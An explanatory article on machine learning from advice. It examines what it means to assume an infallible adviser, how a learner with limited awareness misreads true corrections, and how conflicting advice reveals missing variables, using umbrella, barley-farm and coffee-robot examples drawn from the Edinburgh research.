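# Learning from an adviser assumed to be infallible: mistaken, incomplete and ambiguous advice

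## What it means to assume an adviser infallible

In learning from advice, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to perform a task partly from its own trials and partly from what someone tells it. The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn from what people told it. Researchers call the person who gives the advice an expert, a teacher, a mentor or an oracle. Here, "adviser" covers all of these, and "learner" means the program that receives the advice.

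An adviser is infallible if nothing the adviser says about the task is false. Designers of learning programs often assume an infallible adviser, and most of them also assume that the adviser is honest, knows the task thoroughly and communicates clearly. An adviser can meet some of these assumptions and not others, and how much a learner can safely conclude from advice depends on which ones hold.

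### States, actions and values

Most work on advice uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. For someone leaving the house in the morning, the state is the part of the situation that matters for the choice, such as whether it is raining or dry. The actions are the available choices, such as taking the umbrella or taking the sun hat. Each action brings a reward, a number that scores the immediate result, and leads to a new state, such as arriving at work dry or wet. The new state depends partly on chance, since someone with an umbrella may still get wet, so a description of the task also gives the probability of each next state. States, actions, rewards and these probabilities together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task with repeated choices. A policy is a rule that specifies what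 to do in each state.

The immediate reward is a poor guide to whether an action was wise, because many consequences come later. The action value Q(s,a) takes them into account. It is the total reward the learner can expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, a survey of the field, write it as

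Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here R(s,a) is the immediate reward, P(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in state s′, and V(s′) is the expected total reward from s′ onwards. The sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that carrying the umbrella gives an immediate reward of −1 and wearing the sun hat gives 0. The rest of the day is worth 10 points after arriving dry and 2 after arriving wet. In rain, the umbrella keeps its owner dry nine times out of ten and the hat twice out of ten, and γ is 0.9. Then Q(rain, umbrella) = −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) = 7.28, while Q(rain, sun hat) = 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2) = 3.24. The umbrella has the higher action value even though the hat has the higher immediate reward. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q in every state, where Q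 assumes that all later choices are the best ones too.

A learner starts without these numbers and has to estimate them over many mornings. This is harder in larger tasks, where designers describe a state by a list of variables (rain, wind, temperature and so on) and an action may turn out well or badly because of a variable the learner does not know exists. An adviser can spare the learner much of this work with one sentence, such as this example from *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019): "When it is raining, take your umbrella instead of your sun hat." In symbols, this means Q(rain, umbrella) > Q(rain, sun hat), which gives the learner the order of the two values but not the values themselves.

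### The forms advice takes

Najar and Chetouani define advice as a teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without performing the task. Some advice is general, such as a rule or constraint that the learner receives before starting. Other advice applies to a particular moment, and the learner must work out part of its meaning from the circumstances. The umbrella sentence is a general rule. "Take the umbrella", said at the door, is an instruction for one moment. "You should have taken the umbrella", said in the evening, is corrective feedback, because it implies that the action was wrong and names a better one.

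A learner can also get advice by asking a question, which lets it choose the topic. It might ask what differed between two rainy mornings when the same choice led to different results. In active learning, a long-established method for training classifiers, the program picks the examples it would gain most from and queries a person, known as the oracle, for the correct labels.

In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task and the learner watches. Najar and Chetouani therefore distinguish demonstrations from advice, though they note that some authors group the two together. A demonstrator can make mistakes just as an instructor can, and a demonstration leaves the learner more to guess. For example, someone who sees a neighbour pick up an umbrella on a cloudy morning has to guess whether the reason was the clouds, the forecast or habit.

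Ratings require the least of the adviser. The teacher lets the learner act and then responds with a yes or no, a number between −1 and 1, or a word of praise. A related form is the preference, in which the teacher picks the better of two attempts. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a person who rates actions need not know how to solve the problem, only how to assess the result. *CueLearner* (2025) places in between what it calls relative feedback, in which the teacher indicates how to improve an action without having to supply the best one. Infallibility is therefore a heavier demand on an instructor, who must know beforehand which action is better, than on a rater, who must recognise a bad outcome afterwards.

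### The parts of the assumption

Philosophers of language analysed what makes a good informant long before the question arose for machines. H. P. Grice held that people in conversation generally follow a principle of cooperation, which he divided into four maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives them as Quality (make your contribution true), Quantity (be as informative as required), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear, and avoid ambiguity). A speaker can obey the first and still break any of the others. *Strategic conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2013) restates part of this scheme as rules that normally hold but admit exceptions. Under its Sincerity rule, speakers believe what they say, and under its Competence rule, hearers adopt the beliefs they attribute to speakers. The two rules can fail separately, since an honest speaker can be wrong.

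For an adviser and a learner, five assumptions are worth keeping apart.

1. Sincerity: the adviser says only what the adviser believes. Without it, a message is no longer evidence of what the adviser knows.
2. Correctness: what the adviser says about the task is true. This is infallibility in the strict sense, and without it a learner that always obeys can settle on a worse action for good.
3. Full knowledge: the adviser knows every relevant state, action and value of the task. Without it, the learner will meet situations in which even a careful adviser has no help to give.
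4. Completeness: the adviser says everything that matters. Without it, the learner may never hear of an action or a variable on which the best policy depends.
5. Understanding: the learner takes from the message what the adviser meant. Without it, a true statement can leave the learner with a false belief.

An infallible adviser need not know everything. Someone who knows the weather on one street and speaks of nothing else can be infallible, and some methods for asking for help need only an adviser who avoids traps, which are states whose damage to long-run value no later action can undo. Correct advice can also be incomplete or misunderstood, and designers most easily overlook this point. Asher and Lascarides discuss a courtroom exchange in which a prosecutor asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had an account in a Swiss bank. He replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about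 six months. This was true, but it left out his own account and invited everyone present to conclude, falsely, that he had never had one. A court convicted him of perjury, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Bronston misled on purpose, and deliberate deception by an adviser is outside the scope of this report, but an honest adviser can also leave out facts and invite false conclusions by accident.

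An expert's answer can easily be incomplete. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes a learner that manages a barley farm and knows that it wants a high yield and plenty of protein in the crop. When the learner asks what else it cares about, the expert answers that it cares about bad publicity. This answer is true but omits that the learner also has reason to avoid outbreaks of fungus.

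A learner can misunderstand advice even when the adviser isn't vague. Suppose an adviser remarks, after a wet and windless morning, that the umbrella would have been better than the raincoat. A learner with no notion of wind will apply the remark to every wet morning, even in a gale. The fault lies in the learner's awareness, which is the set of variables and actions it can represent. The advice protocol of Innes and Lascarides is built around such misreadings. Ratings can be misread in a different way. Najar and Chetouani describe some programs that add a teacher's "good" to the immediate reward R and others that treat it as a judgement of the action value Q. A teacher who means that the umbrella was the right choice for the day as a whole is judging Q. A program that adds this rating to R will count the later benefits twice.

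The two papers from the Edinburgh group state their assumptions with unusual care. The expert of Innes and Lascarides has full knowledge of the true task and is "cooperative, and infallible". In the earlier paper by Innes and colleagues, the expert's advice is "always sincere, competent and relevant". Both papers thus assume sincerity, correctness and full knowledge, but they deliberately do not assume complete advice, because human experts often cannot set out everything they know and can only react to what the apprentice has just done. Innes and colleagues also let their expert introduce at most one new term at a time, because the number of possible causal structures grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, and a message full of unfamiliar terms would overwhelm the learner.

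Neither paper assumes that the expert knows what the learner believes. An adviser who could inspect the learner's model would see that the learner was about to take "wet morning" to include gales, and could rephrase. The expert in these papers has only indirect evidence of the learner's beliefs, from the variables that have come up in the dialogue and the actions the learner has performed. In both papers, expert and learner communicate in a formal language agreed in advance, which rules out one common source of misunderstanding, but misunderstandings still arise.

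### Why designers make the assumption

An early framework for advice-taking, which Najar and Chetouani summarise, divides the process into five steps. The program receives the advice, translates it into an internal representation, turns that into something it can act on, adds the result to its existing knowledge, and evaluates the advice. If the adviser is assumed infallible, the program doesn't need to check in the last step whether the advice was true. Designers often settle the translation in advance too, by programming a fixed meaning for each signal.

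Assuming that an adviser is infallible lets a learner treat advice as a fixed constraint. Innes and colleagues associate each piece of evidence, whether a trial or a message, with a formula that must be true of the real task, because otherwise the learner could not have received that evidence. If the expert recommends pesticide, for example, then applying pesticide must be one of the available actions. The learner accepts only models of the task that satisfy all the formulas. A new formula can rule out wrong models but never the right one. The learner therefore never has to recheck old advice, although it may have to give up an interpretation that went beyond what the advice strictly implied.

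Assuming the adviser infallible also settles what to do when advice and experience disagree. The learner of Innes and Lascarides can take the recommended action whenever the situation looks the same to it, even if its own data favour another action. This is reasonable if the adviser is never wrong and the learner has understood the advice. A run of unlucky mornings can make taking the umbrella look like a bad idea, but a true statement about its value should outweigh them.

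Together these properties let Innes and Lascarides prove that their learner's average shortfall from the best policy eventually settles at or below the adviser's tolerance, the size of loss the adviser will accept before speaking. The result holds even if the learner starts out unaware of some of the actions and variables that matter. It requires that every variable affect the best choice somewhere, that the best policy always end an episode of the task, and that the adviser be right. Both papers leave fallible advisers to future work, and Innes and colleagues concede that human teachers make occasional mistakes.

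Occasional mistakes are enough to break a method that relies on permanent constraints. Suppose that a learner turns every piece of advice into a constraint it never drops, and that each piece is independently correct with probability 0.99, which would be excellent by human standards. The probability that a hundred pieces are all correct is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. In the other 63 per cent of cases, the learner has permanently excluded the true description of its task, so the proof's guarantee does not apply.

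Designers can give advice less influence over the learner. One method in Najar and Chetouani's survey trains the learner to predict the teacher's rating, H(s,a), and adds the prediction to the task's own reward, R(s,a), giving R(s,a) + w × H(s,a). The weight w shrinks over time, so mistaken ratings distort the learner's early behaviour and then gradually lose influence, but sound ratings lose influence at the same rate.

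The stricter assumption is common well beyond the Edinburgh papers. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, observed that active learning relies on an oracle who is never wrong, always answers, works alone and charges nothing extra for hard questions. They set out to relax all four conditions. In research on learning rewards from human feedback, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports that methods still typically assume the teacher is optimal or "noisily optimal", although people's feedback is routinely neither.

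A noisily optimal teacher usually chooses well but sometimes slips. In a common version of the model, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its Q value. With the figures from the umbrella example, such a teacher would take the umbrella on about 98 per cent of rainy mornings and the hat on the rest. The model allows only for random errors that become rarer as the stakes rise. It does not fit a teacher who sincerely believes that sun hats keep off the rain and recommends one every time.

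## How true advice is misread when adviser and learner are aware of different things

In Innes and Lascarides' protocol, the adviser knows every variable and action in the task, while the learner starts with only a few of each. The learner cannot observe variables or perform actions it is unaware of. In their motivating example, a program prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects because the patient has a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. Until someone mentions the trait, the program cannot distinguish patients who have it from those who don't, although the two groups need different prescriptions.

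The learner can start out aware of much less than the adviser. In Coffee Robot, one of the tasks on which Innes and Lascarides test their learner, a robot must buy coffee and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. Six yes-or-no variables describe the situation, and the learner is at first aware of only one, whether the owner has coffee. An episode ends as soon as the owner has it, so this variable has the same value whenever the robot must act, and the robot at first can't tell any of those situations apart.

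The adviser mostly leaves the learner alone. It offers a correction only if enough time has passed since the last one, the learner's results are too far below those of the best policy (or an episode has lasted too long), and a better action was available at that step. It then has to decide how to phrase the correction.

### Three ways to phrase a correction

Suppose a learner with no concept of rain has just gone out in the rain wearing a sun hat. The adviser wants to convey that an umbrella would have been better.

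The adviser could describe the whole state, saying that the umbrella is better than the hat on a rainy, windless morning at twelve degrees, and so on through every variable. This would be true and leave the learner nothing to guess, but it would be long, and most of it would mean nothing to the learner. Factory, the larger test task, has 14 variables, and the learner starts out aware of only one, so the first full description would contain 13 unfamiliar terms. Innes and Lascarides rule this out because it would burden the adviser and might confuse the learner.

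The adviser could instead mention only the variables it has reason to think the learner knows. The learner would understand every word, but the statement might be false. If the sentence about the umbrella doesn't mention rain, it also covers dry mornings, when the hat is better. Innes and colleagues explain that an expected reward that depends only on the known variables averages over the possible values of the unknown ones, whereas the adviser is responding to their actual values. An infallible adviser therefore cannot rely on this phrasing.

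The adviser's remaining option is to refer to the moment without describing it, by saying "just now, a′ would have been better than a", where a is what the learner did and a′ is the alternative. In the formal language they share, a special term stands for the state at that moment. The adviser uses it to mean the full state, including the rain, but the learner takes it to mean only the part of the state it could perceive. The sentence is short and true, and it mentions no variables the learner doesn't know, though a′ may be an action the learner has never heard of. Innes and Lascarides choose this phrasing and accept its ambiguity.

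### The two readings as formulas

Write K for the set of variables the learner knows, and s[K] for the values of those variables in state s. Two states look the same to the learner when s[K] is the same for both. If "now" is the full state in which the learner acted, the adviser's statement is

Q(now, a′) > Q(now, a)

The learner does not know the full state, so it cannot store this statement as the adviser meant it. It can store a weaker claim, the partial description:

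There is a state s with s[K] = now[K] and Q(s, a′) > Q(s, a).

In words, some state that looks like this one favours a′. The learner can also store a stronger claim, the default reading:

For every state s with s[K] = now[K], Q(s, a′) > Q(s, a).

In words, a′ is the better action in every state that looks like this one. *Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), a companion paper on tasks with a single decision, makes the "every" explicit. The paper on repeated decisions compares the values of the two actions in the state as the learner perceives it. Either way, the learner chooses a′ whenever the state looks as it did when the adviser spoke.

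The adviser's intended claim is stronger than the partial description but weaker than the default reading. It implies the partial description because the state the adviser had in mind is one of those that look like this one. The default reading goes further by extending a fact about that one state to all the states that look like it. That extension is safe if K contains every variable that affects which of the two actions is better. If K lacks one, the default reading may be false even though the adviser told the truth.

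In the single-decision version, the learner can draw another conclusion from the adviser's known habits. There the adviser speaks only if the learner's action brings, on average, at least the reward r that the learner received this time, and a′ brings more on average than that action. The average reward for a′ is therefore above r, so the learner can conclude that some state it might have reached, starting from what it saw, pays more than r. This remains true whatever variables it discovers later.

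### What a misreading can cost

The following invented figures replace the umbrella payoffs used earlier. It rains on 30 per cent of days, and each day is a separate decision.

| Policy | Reward in rain | Reward when dry | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 8 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Always wear the sun hat | 2 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Umbrella in rain, hat when dry | 8 | 7 | 7.3 |

A learner with no concept of rain cannot follow the policy in the last row. If all days look alike to it, the best it can do is wear the hat every day and average 5.5. One rainy day it wears the hat and gets 2. The adviser remarks that the umbrella would have been better just now, which is true, since the umbrella would have got 8.

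Under the default reading, the learner concludes that the umbrella is better every day. The learner then gains 6 points on each rainy day, which adds 1.8 to its daily average, and loses 3 on each dry day, which subtracts 2.1. Its average falls from 5.5 to 5.2. The learner's own records would eventually have shown that the hat does better overall, but it gives the default reading priority over them, so it does worse than if it had ignored the adviser.

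Whether the misreading does harm depends on how common the hidden condition is. With these payoffs, always taking the umbrella beats always wearing the hat if it rains on more than a third of days. If it rains on half of days, the umbrella averages 6 and the hat 4.5, so a learner that misread the adviser would benefit from its mistake. It would still do worse than a learner that could tell rain from dry weather, which could average 7.5.

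A cautious learner could keep only the partial description, that the umbrella is better on some days that look like this one. It would go on wearing the hat and averaging 5.5. The advice would do no harm, but it wouldn't help either, because the learner still wouldn't know on which mornings to take the umbrella. This is a reason to use the default reading despite the risk. The default reading lets a learner benefit from advice immediately if it already knows all the variables that matter. If it doesn't, two default readings may contradict each other and so reveal that a variable is missing, as the next section discusses.

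### Advice that introduces an unknown action

Innes and colleagues' example of a barley farm shows why a learner needs advice. After several harvests, the learner thinks it knows the best grain and fertiliser for the climate. Then much of the crop comes out deformed. A neighbour explains that the crop is infected with a fungus that spreads in high temperatures, and recommends fungicide. The learner would be unlikely to discover fungus or fungicide by planting more barley.

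The neighbour's explanation introduces the fungus, the effect of temperature and the remedy together. The adviser in the protocol could not do this, because each message can introduce only one new term. Innes and colleagues work through the consequences with different advice. The learner knows about grain, fertiliser, soil type and rainfall, but not about pesticide. The adviser tells it that, in the current circumstances, pesticide without fertiliser would have been better than fertiliser without pesticide.

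The learner now knows from this advice that pesticide exists and that it can apply it. It can also work out that it has never applied pesticide before, because Innes and colleagues assume that nobody performs an unknown action by accident. By default, it takes the advice to mean that pesticide without fertiliser is the better choice whenever the soil and rainfall are the same as this season's. But the adviser may have meant only that this is the better choice when insects are also numerous and local concern is low. The learner has no variable for insects or local concern, and the advice doesn't reveal that either is missing. The learner also can't check past seasons, because it has no record of how many insects there were.

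The partial description is still true, because in some state with this soil and rainfall, the learner applies pesticide and no fertiliser and earns more than it did this season. The 2018 learner builds its model of the farm to fit this claim. It uses the default reading only to check whether pieces of advice are consistent with each other, not to judge how likely good results are, so a misreading does not lead it directly to the wrong treatment. The 2019 learners can act on the default reading, so they can benefit from correct advice sooner but can also suffer the kind of loss in the umbrella example.

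### Awareness in ordinary conversation

People misunderstand each other in similar ways. *Now that you mention it* (Franke and de Jager, 2008) models what happens when someone considers a possibility only after another person mentions it. In one example, a woman looking for her keys tries her pockets, the nail behind the door and the table by the telephone, then gives up. When a boy asks whether she left them in the car, she goes straight out to look.

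The car had not crossed her mind. If she had merely been unsure about it, she would have checked it. She behaved as if the keys could not be there, though she would not have listed this among her beliefs. Franke and de Jager represent her state of mind as a full set of beliefs seen through a filter that hides some possibilities. Suppose that, if she thought of everything, she would give the pocket, the nail, the telephone and the car a probability of 0.24 each and the sugar jar 0.04. With the car and the jar hidden, the other three places get a third each. After the boy's question, the filter no longer hides the car, and the four places she is now aware of get a quarter each. The question gives her no information about where the keys are, but it changes what she should do.

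Another example is closer to the case of the learner with no concept of rain. A farmer wants to bake a cake but has no eggs. Shortbread has not occurred to him, so he makes no assumption about whether it needs eggs. In the model, the two possibilities are a single state because nothing he is thinking about distinguishes them, just as rainy and dry mornings are a single state for the learner. When a friend who is an expert baker suggests shortbread, the farmer becomes aware of it and can also infer that it needs no eggs, since a helpful expert would not otherwise have suggested it. In the single-decision protocol, the learner similarly infers that any variable the adviser mentions must affect the reward, directly or through other variables.

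Franke and de Jager restrict their account to inattention, in which a person already has the concept and a mention is enough to bring it to mind. Someone who has never met the concept needs more than a mention. Innes and colleagues study a learner in this harder position, but they simplify the problem by assuming that once the learner has heard a new term, it can observe the corresponding variable from then on. A real program that had just heard the word "insects" would still have to learn to recognise and count them.

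### Why better language understanding is not enough

A better command of language would not prevent these errors. The formal language of the Edinburgh papers already rules out mistakes about grammar and ordinary terms, and the learner still misreads the advice. The sentence "just now, the umbrella would have been better" contains no word for rain, so even a perfect analysis of its words would not produce one. The learner can know that "just now" refers to a particular moment and still have no way to record what was special about that moment.

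People can often resolve an ambiguity by asking, but they have to notice it first. Franke and de Jager discuss the claim that a student with an essay to write will study late in the library. A hearer who takes for granted that the library is open won't ask whether the claim depends on its being open. The hearer notices the ambiguity only after someone raises the possibility that the library is closed. Franke and de Jager conclude that people need at least a rough memory of what they have heard, so they can reconsider it when they become aware of something new.

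A learner could always suspect that advice has hidden conditions. It might ask, "Is this true of every day that looks like today?" The adviser could not answer reliably, because it doesn't know which days look alike to the learner. A warning that the advice holds only sometimes would stop the learner from taking the umbrella every day, but the learner would still have only the partial description and no way to tell the days apart.

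Knowing the word "rain" would help only if the learner could also tell when it was raining. If it observed rain, even the crude rule of applying advice to every state that looks the same would separate wet days from dry ones. But adding variables can also make the learner apply advice too narrowly. A learner that also recorded the day of the week would apply advice given on a wet Tuesday only to wet Tuesdays, and would need fresh advice for the rest of the week unless it worked out that the day made no difference.

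## How conflicting advice reveals a gap in the learner's model

A learner that misreads advice can't see its mistake directly, because the states it confuses look the same to it, but it can notice when two of its conclusions contradict each other. Innes and Lascarides have the learner treat such a contradiction as a sign that it is missing a variable, and ask the adviser which one. This works only if the adviser is infallible, because otherwise the contradiction could also mean that some of the advice was wrong.

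### Two corrections that clash

Take the learner with no concept of rain, which began taking the umbrella every day after the adviser corrected it on a wet morning. Later, on a dry morning, the adviser remarks that the hat would have been better just now. If now₁ and now₂ are the full states on the two mornings, the adviser has told the learner that

Q(now₁, umbrella) > Q(now₁, hat)

Q(now₂, hat) > Q(now₂, umbrella)

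Both statements are true. But the two mornings look the same to the learner, so its default readings contradict each other, because the umbrella and the hat cannot each be better than the other on all such mornings. The partial descriptions are consistent, since the umbrella can be better on some of these mornings and the hat on others.

The learner can now work out that its model is missing a variable. Each action has one fixed Q value in each full state, so if now₁ and now₂ were the same full state, one of the adviser's statements would be false. The adviser is never wrong, so the states must differ. They agree on every variable the learner knows, so they must differ in one it doesn't know.

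The learner asks which variable differed between the two mornings, and the adviser answers "rain". In the protocol of Innes and Lascarides, the learner then adds rain to the variables it can observe, drops the default readings that conflicted and keeps the partial descriptions.

The learner still has no rule for when to take the umbrella, because the adviser has said that the weather matters but not which action suits which weather, and the learner has no record of whether it rained on either morning. It has to learn this from new trials or from the adviser's next correction, which it will apply only to mornings with the same weather.

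The adviser may also name a variable that differed between the two situations but is irrelevant to the choice. If the wet morning was windy and the dry one calm, "wind" would be a true answer, even if wind has no bearing on whether to take an umbrella or a hat. The learner could then tell those two mornings apart, which would remove the contradiction, but it would still confuse calm wet mornings with calm dry ones. Later corrections could conflict again and prompt another question. Each answer adds a variable, and the task has a finite number of them, so the learner must eventually stop asking.

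### Rewards that no known variable explains

The learner can also find a contradiction in its own records. Innes and Lascarides assume that the same state always gives the same reward. The coffee robot might believe that its reward depends only on whether its owner has coffee, and then receive a larger reward for one delivery than for another. No function of that variable can fit both rewards. The robot then asks which other variable affects the reward, and the adviser might answer that being wet does. The adviser may instead name a variable that the robot already observes but has never connected with the reward.

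For this check the adviser only has to answer a question, so its tolerance for poor results doesn't matter. But the check finds only variables that directly affect the reward. Suppose the reward for a morning's walk depends only on how dry and how comfortable the walker is on arrival, and the learner can observe both. The learner sees that wearing the hat leads to a wet arrival on some mornings and a dry one on others. Its model allows an action to have uncertain results, so it can attribute the difference to chance, and it would need conflicting advice to discover that rain matters.

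The check would also fail if rewards were noisy. Two states that look alike could then give different rewards by chance, and the learner would need many trials to tell noise from a missing variable.

In Innes and Lascarides's paper on single decisions, the learner can also ask what a variable affects directly. It does this when it knows the variable matters, because the adviser mentioned it, but finds no plausible model in which the variable affects anything.

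### Carrying over earlier learning

A learner that discovers rain after a thousand mornings has a thousand records with no entry for rain. It could start again, but would lose everything else it had learned. It could estimate the missing entries, but this would require repeated passes through its whole history, which would take a lot of computation. Or it could judge explanations that involve rain on the new records alone, and the others on all the records. Innes and Lascarides reject this too, because comparing explanations judged on different amounts of data tends to favour the one with less data.

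Their learner instead discards the old records and keeps the conclusions it drew from them. For each action, it has a set of candidate explanations of what determines each variable's next value, and a probability for each explanation. When it discovers a new variable, it turns these probabilities into the starting point, or prior, for what follows:

- an explanation without the new variable keeps a share 1 − ρ of its old probability;
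- the same explanation with the new variable added gets the remaining share, ρ.

In the experiments ρ is 0.1, so the learner initially favours the simpler explanations. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.8 to the idea that whether it gets wet depends only on its location, and 0.2 to the idea that it depends on nothing. After the robot hears of rain, these probabilities fall to 0.72 and 0.18, while "location and rain" starts at 0.08 and "rain alone" at 0.02. New trials then shift the probabilities as usual.

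The learner treats its old predictions similarly. If it used to get wet on half of its walks, it begins by expecting the same whether or not it is raining. It enters this expectation as a small number of imaginary observations, with a setting called K controlling their weight. Real observations soon outweigh them. The learner also keeps its estimates of each state's value and assumes that the new variable makes no difference to them until evidence shows otherwise.

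A new action is easier to add. The learner has never performed it, so the old records contain no data about it, and the learner can start a new model for that action and leave the rest unchanged.

### When the adviser speaks

The learner asks about a missing variable only after two corrections conflict, so what it discovers depends on how readily the adviser corrects it. In the experiments on repeated decisions, the adviser waits until more than 10 steps have passed since its last correction. It then corrects a poor choice only if the learner's average loss since that correction is above the tolerance β, or if the current episode has lasted more than 50 steps.

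The loss is the expected total reward of the best policy in an episode, with later rewards discounted, minus the average total the learner has achieved. Episodes have a length limit because some learners would never finish. The coffee robot, for example, starts out knowing only how to move, so without help it would never deliver coffee, and only the limit would end the episode.

### What the proofs guarantee

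Innes and Lascarides prove Lemmas 2 to 4, which concern repeated decisions, and combine them in a theorem. All of them assume that the best policy always brings an episode to an end.

By Lemma 2, if the best policy uses an action the learner doesn't know, then in the long run either the learner's average loss settles at or below β or the adviser mentions an unknown action.

Lemma 3 covers a learner that knows every action the best policy uses but can't distinguish two states that require different actions, because it is missing a variable. In that case, either the learner's average loss settles at or below β, or the adviser names a variable the learner doesn't know.

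Lemma 4 concerns rewards and has no such alternative. The learner eventually knows the correct reward for every state it can reach with the actions it knows, however tolerant the adviser is.

Theorem 1 guarantees that the learner's average loss settles within the adviser's tolerance. It requires every variable to affect the best choice somewhere, meaning that for each variable there must be two states that differ only in that variable and call for different actions. A variable that made every morning slightly more or less pleasant without ever changing the best choice would not meet this condition. The condition connects the theorem to Lemma 3 because, as long as the learner is missing any variable, it cannot tell two such states apart, so either its loss is already within the tolerance or the adviser will reveal something new.

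The theorem therefore guarantees good results, but not that the learner will understand the task. An adviser satisfied with the results has no reason to correct the learner again, even if the learner got them by misinterpreting the advice.

### How a misreading can survive

The umbrella payoffs from the previous section show how this happens. Suppose it rains on half of all days and the learner starts by wearing the hat every day.

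| Policy | Average reward per day | Loss | Adviser with tolerance 2 | Adviser with tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun hat every day | 4.5 | 3.0 | Speaks | Speaks |
| Umbrella every day | 6.0 | 1.5 | Silent | Speaks |
| Umbrella in rain, hat when dry | 7.5 | 0 | Silent | Silent |

An adviser with tolerance 2 sees a loss of 3.0 and, on a rainy day, recommends the umbrella. The learner wrongly concludes that the umbrella is better every day. This halves its loss to 1.5, which the adviser accepts, so the adviser stops giving advice. Without a second correction that conflicts with the first, the learner never asks its question and so never learns about rain. The result is consistent with the theorem, because a loss of 1.5 is within the tolerance.

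An adviser with tolerance 1 would correct the learner again on a dry day. The two corrections would conflict, so the learner would ask what had changed and could then learn the policy in the last row.

A misreading that makes the learner's results worse will not stop the adviser from speaking. Suppose it rains on only 30 per cent of days and the adviser's tolerance is 1.5. Wearing the hat every day gives a loss of 1.8 compared with the best policy, so the adviser speaks. Taking the umbrella every day raises the loss to 2.1, so the adviser speaks again. In general, the adviser speaks only when the loss exceeds its tolerance, and a misreading that increases the loss keeps it above that level. A misreading can therefore go uncorrected only if it reduces the loss enough to satisfy the adviser.

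An average can still hide serious harm in rare cases. If one patient in 2,000 has the genetic trait that makes the drug harmful, and prescribing it to such a patient loses 100 points, the average loss is only 0.05 points per patient. An adviser with a tolerance of 0.1 would have no reason to mention the trait once the average covered enough patients. A designer who cared about these patients would need a lower tolerance or a separate rule for severe losses.

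### The simulations

Innes and Lascarides tested their learner on two standard tasks with a simulated adviser that followed the protocol exactly. They compared it with a program that knew the true task from the start, one that acted at random, and one that threw away its estimates whenever it discovered something new. They also varied the adviser's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.5; it was normally 0.1. Every learner took a random action one time in ten to keep exploring.

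Coffee Robot has four actions (move, buy coffee, deliver coffee and get an umbrella) and 256 combinations of state and action. Innes and Lascarides averaged results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps each. With the normal tolerance, the robot quickly discovered the actions and variables it needed and settled on the best policy. The version that threw away its estimates also found the best policy but took longer.

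With a tolerance of 0.5, the adviser usually never told the robot that it could get an umbrella. The robot had learned to fetch coffee well enough to satisfy the adviser, and staying dry would have added only a little to its reward. Its final policy was slightly worse, and its cumulative reward hardly changed.

Factory is much larger, with 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action. The learner has to shape, paint and connect two parts, and earns more if the product's quality matches the demand. Bolting the parts together gives high quality and gluing them gives low quality. At first the learner knew of only four actions (bolt, glue and two kinds of drilling) and one variable, whether the parts were connected, so it began as if connecting them were the whole job. Over 20 runs of 10,000 steps, it again converged on the best behaviour, and faster when it kept its earlier estimates.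 Tolerance had a larger effect than in Coffee Robot on how fast the learner discovered new variables and actions and how fast it approached the best policy, presumably because there was more to discover.

The paper on single decisions reports a similar pattern. Innes and Lascarides generated random tasks with 12, 24 and 36 variables and ran each experiment 100 times. In the largest task, a tolerant adviser withheld the last few actions because they would have brought only small gains, and the learner ended with a worse policy.

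These results show that the method can work on fairly large problems when its assumptions hold, but not how it would work with people. The simulated adviser knew the value of every action and never made a mistake, and Innes and Lascarides did not limit the number of messages. They also adjusted both standard tasks slightly so that the best policy would always finish an episode, as the theorem requires.

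### Asking before a contradiction appears

The 2019 learners ask for help only after two corrections clash, a reward doesn't fit or a variable seems to have no effect. Later work at Edinburgh studies learners that can ask before they act. In *Learning Neuro-symbolic Dialogue Strategies for Interactive Symbol Grounding*, Rubavicius, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy describe the resulting dilemma, which is that a question takes up the teacher's time but acting on a wrong guess is worse.

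*Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning* (Rubavičius, 2025), a doctoral thesis, tests a solution on a simulated table of coloured blocks. The teacher gives an instruction such as "show me the two starry green cubes", and the learner starts without the meanings of any of the 13 words for colours, shapes and patterns. It can answer by pointing to blocks, ask to see an example, or ask a yes-or-no question about one block. The learner gains 1 point for pointing correctly and loses 1 for pointing wrongly. For each question, it loses 0.1 points for every block the teacher has to point to and 0.1 for every descriptive word the teacher has to interpret, so it loses 0.5 for asking to see the two starry green cubes and 0.2 for asking whether one block is green.

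The learner gives each option a score:

score = θ₁ × expected information gain + θ₂ × expected reward

The information gain is how much the learner expects the teacher's reply to reduce its uncertainty about which words apply to which blocks. The learner sets the weights θ₁ and θ₂ during earlier training, then chooses the option with the highest score.

The information term partly makes up for the learner looking only one step ahead. Suppose the learner has a probability p of pointing correctly, so its expected reward for pointing is 2p − 1. Asking the question has an immediate reward of −0.5, so a learner that considered only immediate reward would point whenever p was above 0.25. But the answer would let it point correctly, for a total reward of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. A learner that looked two steps ahead would therefore ask unless p was above 0.75.

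The most successful learner also used what words such as "the two" and "every" imply. If the teacher points to "the two starry green cubes", the learner can infer that no other block on the table is a starry green cube, so one answer gives it examples of both what the phrase covers and what it excludes. This learner tended to ask for everything in the instruction at once. A learner that ignored these implications preferred yes-or-no questions, which carried a small penalty, but had to ask more of them. Over 60 tasks, the learner that used the implications earned significantly more reward and identified blocks more accurately.

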